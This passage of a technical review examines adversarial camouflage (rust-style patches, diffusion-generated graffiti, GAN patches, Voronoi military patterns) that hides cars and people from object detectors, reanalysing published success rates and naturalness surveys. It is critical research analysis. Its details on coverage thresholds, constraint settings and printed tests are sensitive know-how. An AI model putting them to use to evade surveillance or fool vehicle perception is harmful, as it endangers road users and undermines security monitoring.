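The attack in DAS uses an attention map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced a network's decision. The loss falls as the high-attention region over the car weakens and splits into pieces. Wang and colleagues reasoned that different networks attend to similar parts of a car, so a pattern that disperses attention in one network should also work on others.

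They ran the attack with and without the naturalness term, but only on classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Sticker only" means they optimised for appearance alone, which left the seed picture almost unchanged. The last column gives the share of the attack's effect that was kept.

| Classifier | Plain car | Sticker only | Attack only | Attack with naturalness term | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
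| Inception-V3 | 74.4 | 59.9 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 91% |
| VGG-19 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 25.9 | 30.2 | 71% |
| ResNet-152 | 73.5 | 47.9 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 97% |
| DenseNet | 71.9 | 75.1 | 51.7 | 55.4 | 82% |

In this test, the naturalness term seems to weaken the attack only a little, but it also did little to make the pattern look more natural. Structural similarity (SSIM) to the harmless version was 0.69 without the term and 0.76 with it. Every run started from the sticker and lasted at most five passes over the training images, so even the "attack only" pattern had little time to change. Larger weights on the term raised the similarity close to 1 but removed most of the attack's effect.

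The sticker alone caused much of the full pattern's drop in accuracy on two of the networks, including 63% of it on ResNet-152. On VGG-19 and DenseNet, the sticker made the car easier to recognise.

DAS had moderate success against detectors not used to create it. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, it lowered precision from 86.0% to 62.1% for Faster R-CNN and from 92.1% to 72.6% for YOLOv5. On a toy car with a printed pattern, YOLOv5's precision fell only from 100% to 92.4%.

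Wang and colleagues also asked 106 people to score the cars for naturalness. They report 60.4% for DAS and between 39.6% and 43.4% for three rivals, including UPC. But they did not include a plain car or a harmless sticker for comparison, and the later PAN ratings placed DAS near the bottom.

### Rust patches and full-car textures against detectors

In *Rust-Style Patch*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used style transfer to make a patch that looks like rust and fools a detector. An attention map showed them where a patch would most disrupt detection, and they covered only that area with the rust pattern, up to a preset size. The patch made the detector miss its target 95.7% of the time on everyday photographs and 78.2% of the time on NWPU VHR-10, a set of overhead photographs.

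How much rust the attack needs is the most useful result. In the digital tests, success depended on the share of the target that the patch covered:

| Patch size (% of target) | 6.0 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 20.4 | 40.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 7.7 | 61.5 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| SSIM | 0.985 | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.897 | 0.812 |

The attack mostly fails when the rust covers less than about a tenth of the surface, and increasing coverage beyond 13.5% barely improves the success rate. A stain of that size is believable on an old truck. Printed patches of the same relative size succeeded 70.6% of the time indoors and 65.3% outdoors. Without training for physical conditions, the success rate was 22.0%.

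SSIM is a poor guide to whether the patch passes for rust. It compares the altered image with the clean one, so it rises as the patch shrinks, whatever the patch looks like, and even a small magenta square could score well. Location also matters to a person, and rust would look more natural on the ships and storage tanks in NWPU VHR-10 than on its tennis courts.

Cai, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer*, covered the whole car with a texture optimised against YOLOv3. Their style loss, which uses Gram matrices from five layers of VGG-19, is essentially AdvCam's, but their reference images show a desert and a jungle, so the texture has to blend in with scenery rather than pass for dirt or decoration. They also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce.

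They removed each term in turn. The scores are again precision in percent. They don't say which style they used for this test, so the comparison here is with the jungle texture, though the desert texture gives nearly the same shares.

| Detector | Plain car | Style only | Attack only | Style and attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 35.9 | 47.8 | 70% |
| YOLOv9 | 82.4 | 65.6 | 42.0 | 55.5 | 67% |
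| SSD | 86.5 | 60.6 | 32.1 | 59.9 | 49% |

Adding the style term reduced the attack's effect by between a third and a half on detectors that Cai and colleagues had not optimised against. They call their texture only marginally weaker than FCA, an earlier full-coverage pattern without a style term, but FCA came from a different procedure, so that comparison does not isolate the style term's effect.

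A jungle print disrupts detection even without adversarial optimisation. The print alone produced 75% of the combined texture's effect on YOLOv5, 62% on YOLOv9 and 97% on SSD, where optimisation added less than one percentage point. Huang and colleagues' harmless pictures on clothing had almost no effect by comparison, perhaps because detectors are trained on many photographs of people in printed shirts but very few of cars covered in leaves.

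Precision is an awkward score for an evasion attack, because it ignores missed cars. A detector that draws ten boxes in a hundred pictures of one car each, and gets nine right, has a precision of 90% although it missed 91 cars. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that most of their successful attacks made the detector miss the car. They also report an attack success rate, averaged over five detectors, of 43.8% for the jungle texture, 51.7% for FCA and 29.7% for random noise. By that measure the jungle texture is closer to FCA, and random noise achieves more than half of FCA's rate.

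Cai and colleagues state that the texture evades human observers, but they tested no people. They used formulas that compare a picture of the scene with the car in it to a picture of the original scene. In the desert, SSIM was 0.881 for a car covered in random noise and 0.855 for an ordinary car, which would mean that the noise hid the car better. In the jungle, the texture made without the style loss had the same scores as the full texture, 0.914 on SSIM and 0.082 on LPIPS, which compares a network's internal features. Either the formulas don't measure what the style loss changes, or it changes little. The procedure also copies colours from the style image into the texture, which might explain why both versions match the scene equally well. The style loss made the texture much worse at evading detectors, with no measured improvement in how well it blends in.

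The ranking reversed in the printed test. On 1:24 models of an Audi Q5, YOLOv5's precision was 87.5% for the plain car, 77.8% for FCA and 27.3% for the jungle texture. An inkjet printer may reproduce muted greens and browns better than FCA's colours. But FCA had lowered precision to 27.4% in simulation, and Cai and colleagues warn that they could not control conditions as closely in the photographs. A single set of model-car pictures is therefore weak evidence that a natural style helps in the physical world.

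### Is rust a better disguise than a picture?

In principle, rust stains can disguise an adversarial pattern better than a picture can. People know what a cat or a smiling face should look like, so they notice when an optimiser has distorted one, as Wang and colleagues noticed with UPC's birds, but they have no such expectation of a particular rust stain. Rust also looks normal on an old vehicle, while a picture has to suit the car. And a style loss lets the optimiser move and reshape the stains, which it can't do with a fixed picture.

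But real rust starts at seams, chips and wheel arches, and its streaks run downwards. A Gram matrix contains none of this information, so an optimiser can place realistically textured rust in the middle of a door panel. An attacker could add a mask that allows rust only where water collects, but this would weaken the attack somewhat further. A road crew may also clean or replace a stained sign without suspecting anything, while a sticker on a van might stay for years.

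The studies described here don't settle the matter, because none showed people the same car with adversarial rust and with an adversarial picture. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) comes closer to the question than AdvCam's own human test, but it had people rate artificially damaged traffic signs, not cars.

It is just as hard to compare how much effectiveness the two approaches lose. DAS kept 71% to 97% of its effect with the naturalness term and the jungle texture kept 49% to 70%, but DAS used a light penalty against classifiers, while Cai and colleagues tested one balance of terms against detectors. Still, a style loss could plausibly weaken an attack a lot, because networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects and the correlations in a Gram matrix describe texture. Fixing those correlations to match leaves or rust rules out many of the changes that would mislead a detector most,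 leaving only placement and the small deviations the penalty allows. The SSD result fits this explanation, since the style and the attack together did hardly better there than the style alone.

These experiments are now dated, since their targets are mostly detectors and classifiers from 2014 to 2020. Only Cai and colleagues included a detector as recent as YOLOv9. Style transfer is still in use. *STEAM* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), co-written by one of AdvCam's creators, uses it against classifiers that label whole scenes in overhead images, and other researchers retested AdvCam on aerial photographs in 2026. DAS now serves mainly as a baseline, for example in *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection*, which compares a new vehicle texture with nine earlier methods. The closest successor in purpose is *Flexible Physical Camouflage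 Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2026), which reports an adjustable trade-off between evasion and visual stealth and includes physical tests on a 1:24 model and an evaluation by people.

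## Graffiti and other patterns drawn from image generators

A style loss compares a pattern with a single reference photograph, so the result depends heavily on that photograph. An image generator offers a broader standard because it is trained to produce images that resemble a large collection of pictures. An attacker who accepts only patterns that the generator can produce should therefore get something that looks like a picture rather than noise. This restriction is called a generative prior. To apply it, the attacker edits the generator's input numbers instead of editing pixels directly.

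### Searching the inputs of a GAN

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, were among the first to try this against detectors, aiming to hide people with a picture worn on the chest. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), each of which consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish such images from real ones. Hu and colleagues mostly used BigGAN, trained on photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Its generator takes 120 latent numbers and a class label, here "dog", and produces a picture of a dog.

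At each step, the generator draws a picture, the program pastes it onto the clothes of people in photographs, and the detector scores the result. The program then backpropagates the gradient through the detector and the generator to the latent vector. From each photograph, the loss uses only the box with the highest product of objectness (the detector's confidence that the box contains any object) and probability of being a person. The loss also includes a small roughness penalty.

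A free search over latent vectors can still produce nonsense. The generator is trained on vectors whose numbers come from a standard normal distribution, and 99.7% of those numbers lie between −3 and 3. Hu and colleagues therefore clip every number to the range from −τ to τ after each step. At τ = 2, for example, 2.7 becomes 2 and 0.4 is unchanged. Lowering τ favours realism but gives the attack less freedom. Their default was τ = 50, far beyond any value used in training, so in the main experiments the clipping can have done little to keep the search near typical inputs. The "dog" label probably did more to keep the patch recognisable.

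Others had the same idea that year. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes TnT, an attack on image classifiers that searched a GAN trained on pictures of flowers.

### What the dog patch gave up

Hu and colleagues compared their patches with one that Thys and colleagues had optimised pixel by pixel in 2019. The table gives AP in percent for the dog patch made against YOLOv2. Each detector's boxes on the unaltered photographs served as the correct answers, so AP without a patch would be 100. A plain grey patch lowers AP by 25 to 40 points because it covers part of the person. The last column therefore uses the grey patch's AP, rather than 100, as the baseline for calculating the share of the attack's effect that is kept.

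| Detector | Grey patch | Dog patch | Unconstrained patch | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (attacked) | 72.7 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 86% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2 | 43.5 | 22.5 | 59% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5 | 32.1 | 8.7 | 60% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 50.6 | 12.9 | 30% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7 | 24.9 | 3.3 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 52.5 | 39.4 | 41% |

The dog patch keeps most of the unconstrained patch's effect on the detector it was made to attack, and about half on average on the other five. These results show no sign that the constraint helped transfer. Even a dog patch made directly against Faster R-CNN, which left it with an AP of 42.5, was slightly weaker than the unconstrained patch that Thys and colleagues had made against a different detector. The two patches came from different procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. It also lacks the most useful control,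 an ordinary photograph of a dog.

The choice of subject mattered. The best dog patch brought YOLOv4-tiny down to 8.7, while a penguin left it at 19.1, a bulbul at 24.4 and a peacock at 25.2. Anime faces from another generator left it between 34 and 40. Some of these differences are due to luck. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports three runs of the basic method from different starting points, averaging 14.95 with a standard deviation of 4.44. The 8.7 was therefore a lucky run, and a gap of a few points between two single runs means little.

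The generator also seems to limit how robust a patch can become. Hu and colleagues trained one patch under every distortion in their study, including rotation, creases, blur and partial covering. Under those same distortions, the detector's AP was 60.4 with this patch, hardly lower than the 63.4 with a patch trained without any. They suspect that the generator cannot produce an image that withstands all the distortions at once.

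### Votes on the patches, and a T-shirt

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys, each with 24 people, and asked participants to vote for every patch that looked natural. One survey mixed three generated patches with 12 from earlier attacks, and the other mixed six generated patches with six real pictures. Among the examples they print, each generated patch got votes from between 62.5% and 75% of participants. A real photograph of a dog got 100%, and the patch by Thys and colleagues got 8.3%. The patch from *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that resembled a Seurat painting, which was made without a generator, got 50%.

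People voted on these pictures without seeing anyone wear them. The PAN study found that a picture that looks natural by itself may look wrong on a car.

Hu and colleagues also made five patches with different limits on the latent vector and had ten people rank them by how natural they looked. The higher a patch ranked, the less it lowered the detector's AP. They call this trade-off inevitable, because a detector trained on many photographs has learned to ignore the variations that occur in them.

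For the physical test, they printed a 30 by 40 centimetre patch on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer beside someone in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt, but it detected the wearer of the patch in 24% of frames in a laboratory, 38% in a hallway and 43% on grass. In further outdoor tests, reported in the supplement, the detection rate was 51% for a wearer who faced the camera and 82% for one who turned. Again, no one wore a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog for comparison.

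A flat picture that stops working when its wearer turns would be of little use on a car, which other drivers see from every side. Covering the car's whole surface solves this problem but requires a generator that can produce more than a picture of one small animal.

The method of Hu and colleagues needs the detector's internals to compute a gradient. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) removed that requirement with an evolution strategy, which tries many latent vectors around a starting point, checks which ones lower the detector's score, moves the centre towards those and repeats. Meanwhile, diffusion models had overtaken GANs in image quality. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) and *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) both used diffusion models to make patches against detectors.

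### How CNCA paints a car from a prompt

*CNCA* uses a diffusion model to generate camouflage for the whole surface of a car. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. In a text-to-image model, a written prompt guides every step. *CNCA* runs an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model, for 20 steps per image.

A text encoder first turns the prompt, say "yellow black graffiti", into a series of vectors. CNCA appends one more vector of the same width, the adversarial vector A. It works like an extra word in the prompt, one that no language contains and whose meaning the optimiser sets. The ordinary words ask for graffiti, and the invented word pushes towards graffiti that the detector fails to recognise as a car:

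texture = generator( A, text features )

A ← clip( A − step size × gradient of the loss, −τ, τ )

(The formula as printed adds the gradient, which would make the car easier to detect. Subtracting it must be what the team meant.)

Clipping applies to each element separately, so with τ = 0.5, the vector (0.3, −2.1, 0.8) becomes (0.3, −0.5, 0.5). Raising τ increases the invented word's influence on the picture until it overrides the real words. CNCA doesn't report how large the elements of an ordinary prompt's vectors are, so its values of τ can only be compared with one another. The team also had to tune τ by hand for each prompt.

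The evasion loss scores each predicted box by multiplying its overlap with the true box, its objectness and its confidence in the class "car". If s is the highest score in the image, the loss is −log(1 − s). Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give losses of 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11, so the optimisation gives most weight to the views in which the detector is most confident.

A car's texture is a flat image cut into pieces for the doors, the bonnet and so on. The usual layout scatters these pieces, so a brushstroke that runs across the flat image would end abruptly at the edge of a door and reappear on the roof. The team rearranged the pieces so that, as far as possible, neighbouring panels sit next to each other in the image.

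The pattern was optimised against YOLOv3 with 40,960 images of an Audi E-Tron in the CARLA simulator, under 16 combinations of sunlight and fog, and tested on another 8,192. A second network added shadows and haze to the rendered car. The method takes more computation than optimising pixels because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model as well as the renderer and the detector.

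*CNCA* claims to be the first to use diffusion models for natural-looking physical camouflage. This is debatable, because *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation*, an early version of the adjustable method mentioned above, appeared in February 2024 and also learns patterns for a 3D object from a diffusion model.

### How much a random pattern achieves

The CNCA experiments included a car with a random pattern as a control, which most vehicle studies lack. The table gives AP@0.5 for a CNCA texture made with the prompt "colorful camouflage". The last column is the drop in AP@0.5 caused by the random pattern divided by the drop caused by CNCA.

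| Detector | Normal car | Random pattern | CNCA | Random pattern's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 0.712 | 0.642 | 0.485 | 31% |
| YOLOF | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.538 | 25% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.803 | 0.625 | 0.436 | 49% |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 0.778 | 0.694 | 0.536 | 35% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.470 | 33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.771 | 0.672 | 0.504 | 37% |
| Average | 0.779 | 0.678 | 0.495 | 36% |

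On average, CNCA lowers AP by 0.284, while unusual but unoptimised paint lowers it by 0.101. Over a third of CNCA's effect may therefore come from the paint being unusual rather than from the optimisation. The remaining 0.183 is still substantial, and it holds up well on detectors that were not used to make the texture.

CNCA lowers average AP to 0.495, slightly further than ACTIVE (0.504), an earlier method that optimises pixels directly. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a natural appearance, because the two methods also differ in how they render the car and apply the pattern to it. Changing τ within CNCA gives a fairer estimate of how much looking natural weakens the attack.

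The random pattern is an imperfect control, because an attack that looks like graffiti should be compared with ordinary graffiti. Detectors also respond erratically to unusual paint. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) tested a random texture on the same model of Audi against the detector DETR, in nine kinds of simulated weather and from one fixed camera position. The normally painted car scored an AP of 1.00 every time. The random texture also scored 1.00 at noon and in light fog, but 0.53 in light rain, 0.10 at dusk and zero at night. Its average over the nine conditions works out at 0.42, which is lower, and so better for evasion, than the 0.49 of CAMOU, a published attack that PAN's participants rated the least natural of all. When the camera moved around the car, the random texture was at least as effective on every path as a texture that Phute and colleagues had optimised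 against DETR.

They did not test CNCA, and a score that jumps between 0 and 1 as the lighting changes is too unstable to be strong evidence on its own.

### Graffiti, snakeskin and zebra stripes

A user can choose the pattern by changing the prompt. CNCA tests six prompts against YOLOv3, which scores 0.712 on the normal car and 0.642 on one with a random pattern.

| Prompt | AP@0.5 | Fall below the random pattern |
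|---|---|---|
| Yellow black graffiti | 0.479 | 0.163 |
| Colorful camouflage | 0.485 | 0.157 |
| Snake texture | 0.486 | 0.156 |
| Colorful graffiti | 0.508 | 0.134 |
| Colorful balls | 0.516 | 0.126 |
| Zebra stripes | 0.561 | 0.081 |

Zebra stripes have 65% of the effect of yellow and black graffiti when the normal car is the baseline, but only half when the baseline is the random pattern.

The team observes that prompts for natural objects (balls, snakes and zebras) gave weaker attacks than abstract ones, by about 0.03 on average. Without the zebra, the gap falls to 0.01, and snakeskin did as well as camouflage. Zebra stripes may leave the optimiser less room because they have two colours and a regular rhythm, while graffiti can contain almost any shape in any colour. That freedom would make graffiti a good disguise from the attacker's side too. But each prompt had only one texture, and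 results in the GAN experiments varied a lot between starting points, so only the zebra's weaker result looks at all secure.

### What 45 people thought of the cars

Forty-five people used an online form to rate pictures of the painted cars from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (very natural). Most knew little about adversarial attacks. They saw every car from the same camera positions, with the methods in random order.

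| Finish | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal car | 4.68 | 0.67 |
| CNCA | 2.84 | 1.09 |
| FCA | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| DAS | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| DTA | 1.86 | 0.98 |
| ACTIVE | 1.84 | 0.99 |

With 45 raters, the standard error of CNCA's mean is about 0.16, so its lead over the other attacks is real. Its mean is 35% of the way from ACTIVE's to the normal car's, but still below the middle of the scale. People found it less strange than the other four camouflaged cars, but still strange enough to notice.

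The attack itself may account for very little of the missing 1.84 points. In the PAN study, a harmless painting lowered a car's rating nearly as much as the best-rated attack did, and a car fully covered in real graffiti might not score much above 2.84 either. The survey did not include such a car. If it scored the same, CNCA would have succeeded completely as imitation graffiti, and the low rating would only mean that people don't expect graffiti on an Audi. They might well expect it on a delivery van, but the survey did not include one.

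### Tightening and loosening the limit

For the prompt "yellow black graffiti", the team made five textures with different limits on the adversarial vector. The share kept is a texture's fall in AP divided by the largest fall in the table, at τ = 0.5.

| Limit τ | AP@0.5 (YOLOv3) | Fall from 0.712 | Share kept | Naturalness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 0.106 | 40% | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.263 | 100% | 3.54 |
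| 1 | 0.479 | 0.233 | 89% | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 0.231 | 88% | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 0.192 | 73% | 1.71 |

The texture's score of 4.79 can't be compared with the normal car's 4.68 because the two are on different scales. *CNCA* describes the scores in this table as average ranks, and they add up to 14.83, close to the 15 that average ranks of five items must total. A score of 4.79 therefore means that nearly everyone placed that texture first out of five. The participants ranked flat texture images, not cars, and did so partly by how well each one matched the prompt. Their answers show which image looked most like yellow and black graffiti, but a car covered in it could still look odd.

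At the most natural setting, the attack keeps 40% of its best effect, lowering AP by 0.106. The random pattern lowered AP by 0.070 on the same detector, so the optimisation may have added only about 0.04 to the effect of any unusual paint. Testing a texture made from the same prompt without the adversarial vector would show how much the optimisation added, but the team reports no such test.

Raising the limit τ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the attack two and a half times as strong, but the texture drops from a near-unanimous first place for naturalness to the middle of the ranking. According to *CNCA*, raising the limit makes the textures less natural and the attack stronger, but this is true only of the first step. Each further increase weakens the attack, and all three looser settings also rank below τ = 0.5 for naturalness, so an attacker would have no reason to choose them. The graffiti texture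 in the comparison of prompts has the same AP as the one at τ = 1, so that comparison apparently used a limit of 1, although 0.5 gave a stronger attack and a more natural texture.

A looser limit can't raise the lowest attainable training loss, so either the search must have failed to find textures at least as good as the one at 0.5, or it found them and they didn't score well in the test.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the search failed. The gradient reaches the adversarial vector only after passing back through the detector, the renderer and a 20-step image generator. While the vector is small, the generator's inputs are close to those it was trained on, and a small change to the vector probably makes a small, sensible change to the picture. When the vector is large, the picture may change abruptly, so a step that should help according to the gradient may make the result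 worse. A tight limit on the vector's size would keep the optimiser where the gradient is reliable. The low ranks at 1.5 and above fit this explanation, since they suggest that the generator had stopped drawing recognisable graffiti.

Chance could account for part of the pattern. If CNCA varied between runs as much as the GAN patch did, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The step from 0.449 to 0.479 is 3 points, well within that, and the step from 0.449 to 0.520 is 7.1 points, only slightly more. The 15.7-point difference between limits of 0.1 and 0.5 would be hard to attribute to chance. This is a rough guide, because the standard deviation comes from a different method and detector, but it suggests that the tightest limit does weaken the attack and that the decline beyond 0.5 might be due to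 chance.

Overfitting is a weaker explanation, because the team used over 40,000 training images, tested in the same simulator and weather, and attacked YOLOv3 throughout. The loss also differs slightly from AP. It depends only on the highest-scoring box in each image, so a texture could lower the loss without a matching drop in AP.

The team could separate these explanations with little extra work. They could repeat each setting from several starting points, and start the search at τ = 1.5 from the texture found at 0.5. In the second test, an effective optimiser should end with a training loss no higher than it started with. If it did and AP still rose, the problem would be the loss function or overfitting, not the search.

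### Later diffusion methods

Later work differs mainly in which of the generator's inputs the attacker changes. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), some methods against detectors alter the half-formed image during generation. Others intervene only at the last step, or change a masked part of an existing picture so that the user's chosen style survives. *Diff-NAT* (2026) optimises the prompt and the latent code together. Changing the prompt moves the search between kinds of subject, and changing the latent code adjusts the details within one. Optimising the prompt is sensible given how much CNCA's results depended on it, but it presumably gives a user who wants graffiti less control over the pattern. *Diff-NAT* reports better realism and stronger attacks than rival methods in digital and physical tests. Diffusion models can also edit photographs of vehicles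 directly, as in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*.

No 2025 or 2026 study of diffusion-based vehicle camouflage found for this report has a table like CNCA's, which compares naturalness with evasion at several strengths of one constraint. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by the four researchers who created CNCA, returns to optimising the texture directly. It attacks driving systems that merge the views of six cameras into a map of the surroundings seen from above. It uses a roughness penalty for naturalness and reports no human ratings. In simulation, the new texture lowered the attacked system's AP from 0.618 to 0.191, compared with 0.567 for the CNCA texture. This is weak evidence of how much a generative prior reduces evasion, because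 the team had made the CNCA texture for a different kind of detector.

### Printed on a model and on a real car

For the physical test, the CNCA team printed a texture and applied it to a 1:12 model of the Audi. They photographed this model and a normal one 96 times each, at various heights, angles and distances.

| Detector | Normal model | CNCA model |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 0.705 | 0.363 |
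| YOLOX | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| SSD | 0.704 | 0.237 |
| CenterNet | 0.846 | 0.628 |
| RetinaNet | 0.917 | 0.692 |

AP fell by between 0.22 and 0.47. On YOLOv3 it fell by 0.342, compared with 0.227 in simulation, although attacks tend to weaken in print. The printed attack may have been stronger, or a toy car in odd paint may be harder to recognise than a simulated one. A third toy car with a random pattern would have distinguished between these explanations, and the team had used such a control in simulation. They also describe printing five types of adversarial camouflage but give results for only one. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) reports the group's other test on 1:12 models, which was much larger, with 4,032 photographs of seven cars in sunlight, shadow and darkness. It also included an unpainted car but no random pattern.

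Lyu and colleagues later printed the CNCA texture, stuck it to a full-size Audi, and collected 150 samples at various distances and angles from a platform with six cameras. They did the same with the car in normal paint and in their new texture. Across four perception systems, CNCA hid the car in 29% to 43% of the cases in which the system had detected it in normal paint, and the new texture hid it in 42% to 64% of these cases.

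The texture was made in a simulator against YOLOv3 in 2024, so its transfer to a full-size car and to systems that work quite differently is impressive. But the percentages overstate the texture's effect. They measure how often a system missed the camouflaged car after finding it in normal paint, and detectors miss some cars by chance. If a system found the normal car in 90% of samples, and its misses were random, a second set of samples in the same normal paint would show a "success rate" of 10%. Odd paint would raise that rate even without optimisation, and Lyu and colleagues did not test a random pattern on the car.

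## Patterns held to the colours and shapes of military camouflage and ordinary paint

The graffiti texture on the full-size Audi contained far more shades than anyone would mix by hand. Armies usually paint their vehicles in large patches of a few flat colours, and camouflage clothing has a similarly small palette. A detector-evading pattern within those limits would be cheaper to produce and might pass for ordinary camouflage. But the optimiser would have far fewer patterns to search, because it could only arrange a handful of colours instead of giving each pixel any colour.

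### Camouflage from movable points

In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) designed a pattern for a T-shirt and trousers that imitates digital camouflage, in which small square pixels form irregular patches. Their method, AdvCaT, hides people rather than vehicles from detectors, but the same technique would work on any surface.

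Each colour in the palette has its own control points, scattered over the fabric. In a Voronoi diagram, every pixel takes the colour of the nearest control point, which divides the surface into polygons. Moving the points reshapes the polygons. But a tiny movement changes nothing for most pixels and abruptly flips a few at the borders, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. Hu, Chu and colleagues therefore replace the nearest-point rule with probabilities:

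weight of a colour at a pixel = sum over that colour's points of exp( −distance / α )

The probability of a colour is its weight divided by the colours' total weight. Suppose a pixel is 1 unit from a green point and 2 units from a brown one. With α = 1, the weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the pixel has a 73% chance of being green. With α = 0.2, the chance is over 99%, so the result is nearly the same as under the original rule.

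Since each pixel needs a single colour in the end, the program draws one at random. It gives every colour k a random number g_k from a Gumbel distribution and takes

chosen colour = the k with the largest g_k + log( probability of k )

This selects each colour with exactly its assigned probability. During training, a smooth approximation blends the colours, with most of the weight on the selected one, so that the gradient can pass through. The final texture uses the selected colours unblended, so it contains only palette colours.

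The optimiser also controls part of the random draw. Each g is −log(−log u), where u is a number between 0 and 1, and

u = (1 − λ) × fixed random number + λ × trainable number

At λ = 0, the optimiser can only move the control points. At λ = 1, it can put any palette colour on any pixel, and the patches may break up into speckle. Hu, Chu and colleagues used 0.7, which is fairly loose. At that setting, if the fixed numbers are all 0.5, the optimiser can give a pixel a colour about 12 times less probable than the most likely one, compared with 2.4 times at λ = 0.3. Evasion was poor at low values of λ and strong at high values, but at λ = 1 the pattern looked "somehow strange". Nobody rated the patterns at different settings, so it's unclear how much less natural they look as λ rises.

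### AdvCaT on fabric

In simulation, Hu, Chu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector drew no confident box that overlapped the person by more than a set ratio. The table gives success rates in percent against Faster R-CNN at three values of that ratio. The 2019 patch is by Thys and colleagues, and the GAN patch was made with the same method as the dog patch. Both were tiled over the clothes. AdvTexture is an earlier, garish repeating pattern.

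| Pattern | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| GAN patch | 42.47 | 43.66 | 67.40 |
| 2019 patch | 69.33 | 72.27 | 85.97 |
| AdvTexture | 1.44 | 21.73 | 99.98 |
| AdvCaT | 95.18 | 99.21 | 99.52 |

At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, AdvTexture is slightly better than AdvCaT. At 0.1, AdvTexture mostly fails because the detector still draws a box on the person, though the box is the wrong size. That error would hardly matter to a guard watching the screen. AP@0.5 also counts such a box as wrong, so it can make an attack look more effective than it is.

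AdvCaT seems to lose nothing by keeping to a palette, at least against the detector it was made for. Every colour combination that Hu, Chu and colleagues tried succeeded more than 97% of the time. Transfer was uneven. The pattern made against Faster R-CNN succeeded 92% of the time against the closely related Mask R-CNN, 65% against Deformable DETR, 28% against YOLOv3 and 18% against YOLOv2. (Their text gives 23% for YOLOv3, but in their table that figure belongs to a different pattern.)

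For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on fabric and had it tailored into outfits. Three actors turned slowly in a circle 3 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per outfit. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 85.9% of frames, but never missed anyone in random camouflage. When an AdvCaT outfit was optimised without simulating how cloth stretches and folds, the detector missed the wearer in only 19.3% of frames, so modelling the fabric contributed most of the physical effect. The success rate stayed above 61.5% when the camera was less than 4 metres away, which is very close for a surveillance camera.

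Ninety-three people rated pictures of eight T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). AdvCaT scored 4.89, significantly higher than the other five adversarial shirts. Two shirts with common textures scored 6.08 and 5.05, so AdvCaT was 0.16 points below the lower of them. This is the smallest gap between an adversarial pattern and a harmless one in any of the human studies so far. But the raters saw only a T-shirt, while the attack also needs the trousers, and a full camouflage outfit attracts more attention.

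*AdvTiles* (2026) builds clothing camouflage from small learnable tiles in a fixed set of colours. The reasoning is that a pattern optimised as a whole depends on the camera seeing all of it, which folds, distance and partial covering prevent.

### Moving only the patches

AdvCaT can adjust individual pixels. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, lets the optimiser move only 256 points on a square pattern. The optimiser therefore adjusts 512 numbers, compared with 196,608 for a free pattern of 256 by 256 pixels in three colour channels. The result looks like splinter camouflage, a style with sharp-edged polygons, in a palette such as woodland or desert.

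As a control, the team made three more patterns for each palette with the same colours and number of patches, but left the points in random positions. They dressed computer-rendered people in both kinds of pattern and ran YOLOv10 on the images. The scores are AP averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure than AP@0.5.

| Palette | Random | Optimised | Random, new backgrounds | Optimised, new backgrounds |
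|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
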